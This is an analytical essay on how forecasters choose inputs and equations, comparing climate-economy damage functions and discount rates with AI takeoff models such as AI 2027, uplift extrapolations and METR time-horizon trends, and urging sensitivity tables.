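Evidence does not narrow δ or η much. Financial and economic data suggest a δ of 2 to 5 percent for people's own saving and spending, and anything above 2 percent makes even a moderate climate policy hard to justify. Stern and others reply that we can't infer how people ought to treat later generations from how they treat their own future. For η, Pindyck finds a range of 1.5 to at least 4 in the economics literature, and 1 to 3 if it expresses dislike of inequality between generations. An extra dollar for people twice as rich as we are counts for half as much as a dollar for us if η is 1, and an eighth as much if η is 3.

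Pindyck concludes that δ is a "policy parameter", which policymakers choose and economists cannot discover. Someone who believes that human character is improving and that our great-grandchildren will deserve more than we do might even choose a negative value. Pindyck regards this freedom to choose δ as a defect in the models, because if nobody can determine its value, an IAM can only produce a wide range of carbon prices.

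The same observation can serve as a defence. If δ is an ethical choice, a model can't be expected to find it, and the modeller's job is to declare it. When a model gives a carbon price for each of several declared values, a minister who refuses to discount her grandchildren's welfare can see what carbon tax that refusal implies. The US working group chose 3 percent as a middle-of-the-road rate without saying whether it was correct. This was a sensible way to reach a number several agencies could accept, but it left the value judgment unstated.

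This defence covers only some of the inputs. Growth, g, is a forecast that will turn out right or wrong. η is partly an ethical weight and partly a description of how people behave towards risk, which data can inform. The coefficient in the damage function is an empirical quantity, so a modeller without evidence for it is guessing.

### Numbers borrowed from other models

Most climate modellers set the damage coefficient so that the loss is close to nothing at 1°C of warming, 1 or 2 percent of GDP at 2°C, and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C. To justify such figures, Nordhaus cited the IPCC's 2007 report, which put the loss at 1 to 5 percent of GDP for 4°C. Pindyck found that the IPCC had taken those percentages from its own survey of several IAMs, which makes the justification, in his words, "a bit circular."

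Circular calibration makes a group of models look better supported than it is. A reader who sees DICE agree with the IPCC counts two pieces of evidence, even though the IPCC figure is largely an average of results from DICE and similar models. If the early modellers were all wrong in the same direction, later modellers who check their work against the consensus will repeat the mistake with more confidence.

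Takeoff forecasters face the same danger in a much smaller field. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its simple uplift model alongside the full one and reported that the two give similar results. One of the simple model's three inputs is the uplift at which an Automated Coder (AC) arrives. The forecasters took the full model's figure of 32x in the median case and lowered it to 20x, because companies can also use AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The two models therefore agree partly because this input was derived from the full model.

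Forecasters also adopt each other's opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo's evidence pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months for uplift, but he raised his estimate to 5 months in partial deference to Eli Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Averaging in other people's views is usually wise, but anyone who later finds these forecasters in agreement should not count their estimates as independent.

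Kokotajlo was also struck that three ways of estimating when an AC will arrive, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, independently gave almost the same date. However, the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and the three share the rest of the model. The group says it tried not to look at results while choosing values, but admits it may still have leaned towards its existing views. It also discloses that Lifland had seen the simple model's output before setting his own uplift values. Few readers could have discovered that themselves, and other forecasters should publish similar disclosures.

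### Measured, elicited and guessed inputs

An input is measured if another person could repeat the procedure and get about the same number. It is elicited if people with relevant knowledge supplied it in answer to a recorded question. It is a guess if the forecaster chose it, however well informed the choice. Most inputs to takeoff models are a mixture of these types.

Training compute should be the most certain of these parameters, since a company knows how many operations it ran, but outsiders have to estimate it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, added that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, according to a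 Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

An error in the estimate of how much computing power a model used also distorts estimates of software efficiency, because forecasters infer efficiency from the model's capability and that estimate. Suppose they believed that a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶. Its software would be five times as efficient as they thought. If their estimates had been right two years earlier, the true yearly growth factor for software efficiency would be more than twice the one they calculated.

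The measured size of algorithmic progress also depends on the scale of the training run used to measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. Switching to a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. An analyst who tests the idea only at the larger scale would credit the researchers with a fourfold gain, even though most of it depended on having more chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, over which scale changes little, and that the distortion is therefore small. The companies have not published their procedure, and Davidson asks them to release the data.

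Estimates of present-day coding uplift vary widely, even though it should be easy to measure because the people and the tools both exist. The AI Futures Project cites a METR experiment that found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) warned in February that the developers most enthusiastic about AI were probably missing from its data because they did not want to do tasks without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse. METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using a language model to estimate from 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Epoch AI used similar estimates in a study of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex software and advises treating them as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built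 less or something different.

Even a direct count of output needs a guess before it becomes uplift. A July note from METR (2026) starts with researchers who produce eight times as much code as before, and assumes that nothing else they do has sped up. If coding takes up a share β of their time, and code and other work can partly stand in for each other, the uplift is

U = 8^β

The note sets β at 0.5, "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", which gives 2.8x. A β of 0.3 would give 1.9x, and 0.7 would give 4.3x. The note recommends varying β in a fuller analysis.

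The input that now matters most to the AI Futures Project's dates is another mixture of measurement and judgment. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the factor of two could be from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot repeat most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

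Lifland and colleagues converted these findings into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, and called the METR report the biggest single source for their November forecasts. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. The bottom of METR's range is hardly any speedup. That doesn't make 1.7 a bad estimate, but readers need to see the date the same procedure gives for a 1.3-fold speedup, which Lifland and colleagues say would not surprise METR.

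Among the inputs that nobody can measure, the threshold for full automation of coding has caused the most trouble. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal reports that for the original *AI 2027* model, Lifland chose a time horizon of 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic, a fellow forecaster on the team, chose 1.5 months. Lifland's figure is 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of a little over six doublings. At the model's starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, this input alone put them 28 months apart, though a faster-than-exponential curve narrows the gap.

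titotal found a worse problem in inputs that did not look like inputs. The simulations drew many values at random, which gave an impression of thoroughness, but every run started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes. Every run that used the faster curve also assumed that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. METR's own chart had wide error bars around the first number. The second was among the most influential in the model, and titotal could find no explanation for the choice of 10 percent. Lifland's revised version did allow for uncertainty in it. A Monte Carlo simulation only displays doubt about the inputs that the modeller chooses to vary.

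### Whether researchers can replace chips

Arrival dates depend mostly on the inputs above. The speed of takeoff also depends on how well research labour can substitute for the compute that experiments need. A company with a million automated researchers and no new chips might learn more from small, well-designed experiments, or most of its researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a takeoff driven by software alone.

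The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can substitute between labour and compute. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, firms raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, an extra researcher adds nothing without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for runaway progress in software with a fixed number of chips. Written in terms of r, the returns to research effort, their conditions are:

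- If σ is above 1, progress runs away when r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it runs away when r × (1 − γ) is above 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, it runs away only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period while wages did not, so the way these companies changed their mix of the two reveals how interchangeable they are. The equation is

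ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The answer was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu next considered that an experiment close to the frontier needs more compute as models grow. Researchers may need a certain number of these experiments, however much compute each one takes. To allow for this, they added training compute to the equation, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the same 27 observations support either a software explosion or almost complete dependence on chips, depending on whether the equation includes training compute.

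The data are too limited to choose between the two estimates. Each observation is one company in one year. The only information about research compute was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because with a fixed ratio the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, and the data cannot show how companies respond when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate uses better data, but if its equation were correct, adding training compute should have made no difference.

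*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the middle case, in which σ is 1, and gives compute a weight of about two thirds. It finds that this cuts the effective returns to research by a factor of three, leaving them below 1. With that weight, r has to exceed 3 before software progress can run away. The weight also needs a source, and the post proposes getting better estimates by experiment, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

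Companies could help sooner by publishing how they divide their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company has begun to report. Another is the share of AI research that AI performs. A single snapshot isn't enough to estimate σ, which requires seeing how the mix changes with prices, but it could replace the assumed one third with a real figure for one company. Even a perfect estimate would describe human researchers, and automated ones may use experiments differently.

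Until better data arrive, a forecaster should run the model once with 2.58 and once with −0.10, and publish both results. Averaging the two would be less honest, because neither equation supports the average, 1.24, which also falls on the side where a software explosion is possible.

The table below sorts the main inputs. It includes GATE's rate of time preference because the ethical defence of δ applies directly only to that takeoff input.

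| Input | Where the value comes from | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Measured inside companies, estimated outside | Below 10²⁶ operations for most 2026 Claude models; public estimates were higher |
| Algorithmic progress | Measured, but dependent on scale and method | About 1.7x to 5x a year |
| Coding uplift today | Measured in trials, elicited in staff surveys | 1.04x to 4x |
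| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Elicited, then adjusted by judgment | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Time horizon needed to automate coding | Guessed | 1.5 months to 10 years |
| Uplift needed to automate coding | Guessed, with help from a larger model | 20x to 32x |
| Substitution of labour for compute (σ) | Estimated from data that include a guess | −0.10 to 2.58 |
| Time preference in GATE | An ethical choice | For the user to declare |

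### Rerunning the three-number forecast

The simple uplift model is small enough for a reader to test by hand. If U is the uplift today, A is the uplift at which an AC arrives, and D is the number of months in which the extra speed, U − 1, doubles, then

months until the AC = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The resulting date is May 2028, which is the date Lifland and colleagues published for this simple version.

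Two of the three values rely on surveys of Anthropic's employees. In September 2025, 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25x. In April 2026, with a much stronger model, the geometric mean was 4x. The speedup beyond 1x had risen from 0.25 to 3, about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. The stronger model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months.

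Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project argues that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias had been growing. That is right if people exaggerate by a constant proportion, but the two surveys reported different kinds of average, and the first covered an unusual group.

The following table changes one value at a time to another that the forecasters themselves cite. Its last two rows change two values together.

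| Change from the base case | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2x, 5 months, 20x) | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is 4x and doubling time is 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
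| Uplift is 1.2x and threshold is 32x | 7.3 | 36 | August 2029 |

Present-day uplift moves the date more than the other two parameters do, by 20 months between 1.2x and 4x, even though it is the only one of the three that describes something happening now. The formula uses U − 1, so when U is close to 1, a small change in U changes the result a lot. Going from 1.2x to 1.04x, the two ends of the METR result, divides the extra speed by five and delays the AC by almost another year, to April 2030. At exactly 1x, the AC never arrives. A trial can barely detect the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, but that difference moves the date more than the whole dispute over the threshold, which accounts for less than four months.

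The comparison with time horizons helps explain why the AI Futures Project prefers uplift. Each extrapolation needs a starting value, a rate and an end value. With time horizons, researchers can test the starting value on a benchmark, but forecasters' end values differed by a factor of 80. Revenue is similar, since a company's present revenue is known but its revenue at full automation can only be guessed. Estimates of uplift's end value span a narrower range, but its starting value is more uncertain. Switching to uplift was an improvement because it moved most of the guesswork to the starting value, where better measurement can reduce it.

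A commenter on the August post objected to the threshold itself, pointing out that uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, whereas an AC has to work without people. Engineers might become 20 or 50 times as fast and still be needed for one small part of the job. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually becomes able to do every coding task, so in that model very high uplift and complete automation arrive at about the same time. Anyone who doubts that assumption should also doubt the threshold, and no value of A in the table accounts for that doubt.

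The table also leans towards early dates in that the only alternative doubling times the forecasters derive from data are shorter than 5 months. A doubling time of 7 months, which is proportionally about as far above 5 as 3.5 is below it, gives February 2029. A row for a longer value would have been easy to justify, since Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was doubling more slowly than the surveys suggested.

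The base case is now out of date, since the forecasters' November dates put SAR, a later milestone than the AC, in 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their overall uplift gave a later date, mid-2028. The earlier date came mainly from METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace, which again suggests that the present state was the input that most needed attention.

### What a sensitivity table should contain

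To build a one-at-a-time table, the forecaster sets each input in turn to the lowest and highest values that some informed person or study supports, keeps the other inputs at their base-case values, and records the resulting headline figure. Each row names the source of the alternative value and labels the input as measured, elicited, guessed or ethical. Sorting the rows by how much they change the result puts the most influential guesses near the top.

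Without such a table, readers of Epoch AI's GATE model can struggle to find which parameters explain their disagreement with it. Epoch AI lets users change the parameters on a website and gives plausible ranges and justifications in the paper's appendices, which is more than many modellers offer. Yet in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the paper, Greenblatt reported that even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median takeoff, and that he could not tell which parameters were responsible. He had spent about three hours on the review, and a policymaker with less expertise is unlikely to do better in that time.

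The table should also include inputs that the modeller never varied. A row for the 10 percent shrinkage in *AI 2027* would have shown its influence without a critic having to read the code. Assumptions such as the one-third share of research compute need rows too. Whitfill and Wu describe that assumption openly, but a forecaster who quotes only their σ would pass it on without mentioning it.

Changing one input at a time doesn't show how inputs can reinforce or offset each other. In the climate example, changing δ alone adds $1.51 to the present value of the damage and changing η alone adds $2.74, but changing both adds $13.33. In the uplift model, the higher starting value brings the AC forward by eight months and the shorter doubling time by six, but both together bring it forward by only twelve.

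Some combinations are also more believable than others. Someone who trusts Anthropic's staff surveys has a reason to accept both the 4x uplift and the 3.5-month doubling time, which together lead to May 2027, while someone who instead trusts the trial that found a 1.2x uplift has no reason to accept either. A table that varies one input at a time should therefore end with rows that change inputs from the same source together.

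For an input like σ, the row should state which outcome follows when σ is below 1 and which when it is above 1, instead of giving a date. Moving σ from 2.58 to zero changes whether software progress can run away at all. The forecaster should choose the alternative values before seeing how they change the headline result, or say, as Lifland did, which results were already known.

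## Choosing the equations and testing rival forms

A sensitivity table shows how a model's results change when its input values change, while its equations stay the same. If one of the equations has the wrong form, the error affects every row of the table and every run of a Monte Carlo simulation, however widely the modeller varies the inputs.

A wrong parameter value is easier to deal with than a wrong equation, because someone may measure it better, and until then a range of results shows how much it matters. An equation with the wrong shape can fit every observation so far and still be badly wrong outside the range of those observations, which is where people need forecasts. More data from the same range may never reveal the error. Pindyck criticises modellers' freedom to choose functional forms, meaning the shapes of the equations, as well as parameter values, and quotes a colleague's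 boast: "I can make a model tie my shoe laces."

### Two damage functions that agree at 2°C

Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, asked how far the usual quadratic damage function could mislead. The quadratic function that Nordhaus uses gives the share of output left after warming of T degrees as

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

This is almost the same as the function in DICE-2016, since 1/20.46² is 0.00239 and the DICE coefficient is 0.00236. Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, added one term with a high power of temperature:

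1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Below 6.081°C the new term is a fraction raised to a high power, so it stays small until the fraction gets close to 1. It equals 0.0005 at 2°C, where it hardly changes the answer, and 0.91 at 6°C, where it is more than ten times the size of the quadratic term.

| Warming | Output lost, quadratic | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
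| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 5.6% | 25% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The world has warmed by less than 2°C so far, so we can't tell these two functions apart by measuring past damage. Changing the quadratic coefficient doesn't reproduce the difference, because a 50 percent loss at 6°C would require a coefficient almost 12 times as large. The loss at 2°C would then be 10 percent, which few people believe.

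Weitzman has no better evidence for the steep curve than Nordhaus has for the shallow one. He calls the exercise a "stress test" on a toy model and says he chose multiples of 6°C arbitrarily as reference points. He does mention a survey in which 52 experts judged the chances of five major changes, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet or the loss of the Amazon rainforest. Their answers implied that warming of about 6°C would trigger three of the five. That makes a loss of 8 percent look low, but it doesn't justify choosing 50 percent over 30 or 70.

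The choice of damage function matters even when everyone agrees about the climate. Weitzman tried three probability distributions for climate sensitivity, and each gave a 14 or 15 percent chance of eventual warming of 6°C or more if greenhouse gases settle at 700 parts per million, two and a half times the preindustrial level. That chance adds at least 1 percent of output to the expected loss with the quadratic function, and at least 7 percent with the steeper one.

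### An error that better numbers can fix

Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, compared the climate half of DICE-2016 with large climate models on four standard tests. They found that its equations, which some economists had considered out of date and wanted replaced, were good enough but had the wrong coefficients. In the model, too much carbon stayed in the air and temperature responded too slowly. These errors partly cancelled as long as emissions went uncontrolled, which hid them. Under a strong carbon policy, the model's temperature path fell outside the range that climate scientists consider plausible.

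Folini and colleagues refitted the coefficients but kept the equations. The revised model gave a similar social cost of carbon under Nordhaus's settings, about a degree less warming in the long run, and much less sensitivity to the discount rate. They could do this because climate science provides an independent benchmark, which the damage function lacks. They found that uncertainty about the climate alters the social cost of carbon by a factor of four if damage is quadratic, but that this factor depends heavily on the form of the damage function. So even a result about sensitivity to the physics applies only to the damage function used.

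### Whether warming lowers output or growth

Both of the damage functions above subtract a share of each year's output. Apart from a small loss of investment, the economy keeps growing at its old rate, and the damage would end if the warming did. Some economists think that warming slows growth itself, for example by making research or investment less productive. The losses would then accumulate from year to year and remain even if the warming ended.

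If warming lowers the level of output by 1 percent in an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, output is still 1 percent lower after a century. If warming instead lowers growth from 2 to 1.9 percent, the loss is smaller for the first decade (0.1 percent after one year and about 1 percent after ten) but reaches 9 percent after a century.

In principle, past weather can show whether heat affects the level of output or its growth. After an unusually hot year, output should bounce back if heat affects its level, and stay below the old path if heat affects growth. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012) that a year 1°C warmer than usual cut growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points, with no clear effect in rich ones. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton later estimated 800 versions of the relationship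 in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (2021). They could not tell many of them apart by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. The versions in which temperature affects the level of output centred on losses of 1 to 3 percent of GDP by 2100. Among the best versions in which it affects growth, the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent.

Newell, Prest and Sexton lean towards the level effect, because output recovers in versions that allow for a delayed response. But the weather record contains short shocks, while the forecast concerns a permanent change, and a farmer who recovers from one hot summer may not recover from fifty.

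### A curve that reaches infinity

The time-horizon forecast behind *AI 2027* depended on the choice of growth curves. The forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to the horizon at which they thought an AI could replace human coders. They gave roughly 40 percent of the weight to an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and roughly 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve, a term that fits any of the infinitely many curves that grow faster than an exponential. They described theirs in words, saying that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and titotal worked out the equation.

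Call the length of the first doubling T₀ and the shrinkage α. The second doubling takes T₀(1 − α), the third takes T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n increases, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T₀/α. The forecasters' central values were 4.5 months and 0.1, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for n and doubling the starting horizon H₀ that many times gives the horizon at time t:

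H = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58

where t is in months and the power, 6.58, comes from α. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon is 24 hours after 22.5 months and about 470 years of full-time work after 40.5 months. Four and a half months later it is infinite. For any date after that, such as the start of 2030, the formula returns a complex number.

The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/α, so it doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the forecasters' simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do nothing, and is 36 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon. On an exponential curve, it would need more than 13 extra years to catch up. On the superexponential curve, with the central values, it reaches a horizon of 1.5 months only about 15 months later than the other AI. When the user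 ran the whole simulation, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, because the exponential runs now gave much later dates.

An equation that breaks down at some point can still be useful before then. Physicists often use such approximations, and the forecasters could reply that they stop the curve at a finite threshold. The 15-nanosecond test is more damaging than the infinity because it concerns dates before the curve breaks down, and in that test a measurement that should have mattered enormously hardly moved the peak.

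### The reasons for expecting a faster-than-exponential trend

The forecasters' best argument was a guess that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because the longer work requires few additional skills. Each step contains about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about a half, so the guess matches the 10 percent figure. titotal doubts that the longer work requires so few new skills, because an amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, while a year-long job needs someone with experience. AI systems also learn from examples, which are scarcer for long tasks.

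*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) has since tested the idea over the range that METR can measure. It used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

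This counts somewhat against the forecasters, since the easy stretch lies among the short tasks. It is also another possible explanation for some of the rapid growth in 2024, when the leading models were crossing that stretch. But growth did not slow once models passed half an hour, as it should have if the easy stretch were the whole explanation. Fithian's data cannot show whether going from week-long to year-long tasks is easier than going from hour-long to week-long ones, because METR has no year-long tasks.

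The forecasters also argued that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model. But titotal pointed out that this would mean true progress was slower than the release dates suggest, because if early models were ready months before release and recent ones only weeks before, more time passed between them. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The forecasters raised the possibility that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, but did not commit to it. Their remaining argument was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which might be the start of a curve, a permanent move to a faster exponential, or a temporary boost from new training methods.

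### Rival curves for the same data

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 points to show how little the data constrain the choice. One was the forecasters' superexponential with its three numbers refitted, including a shrinkage of 8.4 percent instead of 10. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", also has three fitted numbers, but its doublings speed up gradually and it does not reach infinity in finite time. The two curves fit the past about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

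METR preferred a plain exponential. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which, like the *AI 2027* curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date. But a simple hyperbola has a power of 1, compared with 6.58 for the *AI 2027* curve, so rejecting it does not settle whether a more gradual superexponential fits. METR also declines to fit a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

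titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for why it fits the data or why some of the data don't count, and endorsed none of them. The table gives the date at which each curve reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder, Nikola Jurkovic's 1.5 months and Lifland's 10 years. All six use the 80 percent horizon.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
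| Superexponential, each doubling 20 percent shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The forecasts titotal published in 2025 ranged from about a year away to never, depending on the curve. People had argued far more about the thresholds, but changing the threshold moves the forecast from any one curve by at most four years.

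The forecasters' own mixture covered so little of this range partly because they added the effect of AI on AI research to every run. This made their "exponential" case mildly superexponential and their superexponential case steeper still. The feedback may well be real, but someone who sees two curves with similar weights will wrongly assume that one of them represents steady growth.

### Where measured time horizons stand

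*AI 2027* and its critics had few measurements to argue from in the spring and summer of 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the best 50 percent horizon at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In August, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Someone replied that a superexponential curve on the *AI 2027* website, which was an illustration rather than a model output, showed 4 hours for the end of 2025.

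METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 in January and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The choice of starting year is therefore also a choice of form. The best model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the middle of 2030 at the slowest of these rates and at the end of 2027 at the fastest.

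The newer tasks contributed to the apparent acceleration. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper even though the AI systems had not changed. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

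Growth then outpaced forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks left that the model could not do, and METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

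METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

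These results rule out the two fastest of titotal's six curves. Both required a horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, at 80 percent reliability by the middle of 2026. In November the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours at METR's headline level of 50 percent reliability, and the horizon at 80 percent is always shorter. Other superexponential curves, with less shrinkage or a later start, could still fit the measurements.

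The exponential at the faster pace has done best on the 50 percent measure. METR's long-run trend looks too slow there, as it implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. But the two measures have not always agreed. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies these by 3.3 and a 3.5-month doubling time multiplies them by 10.8:

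| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Slow exponential | Fast exponential | First estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 12 to 14.5 hours |
| 80 percent horizon | 49 minutes | 2.7 hours | About 1 hour |

So the same model's results fit the fast curve at one reliability and the slow curve at the other. METR describes the two trends as very similar, and one model with wide error bars can't overturn that. Still, titotal's curves and the *AI 2027* thresholds all use the 80 percent horizon, and on that measure the slow exponential and quadexp both remain possible. Strictly speaking, so does the logistic, because its 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary and could be raised, though nothing in the data suggests levelling off.

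A doubling of pace at one company does not establish the shape of the growth curve either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats METR's finding that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as a sign that progress is feeding on itself. That may be right, but comparing two periods shows only one change in the growth rate, which fits a one-time step to a faster exponential as well as it fits a growth rate that keeps rising.

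### A good fit to the wrong trend

Any curve through these points also may not describe the work that forecasters care about. METR's longer tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. The November tests included some that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

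*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. Extrapolated to 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

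Naam converted the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measuring it directly. The gap shrinks to factors of 33 and 41 when the comparison uses the same models on both sides, but a factor of 33 is still five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by 18 months at the current pace without changing the shape of its curve. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, real work follows a different curve from the benchmark, and fitting the benchmark more carefully will not reveal that curve.

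### How the forecasters responded

Lifland conceded that the choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary" and that the forecast should ideally have allowed for uncertainty about it. But he found titotal's alternative, quadexp, less plausible than the curve he had used, if the trend is superexponential at all. He gave no data for this preference, and titotal had offered quadexp only to show that another curve would fit.

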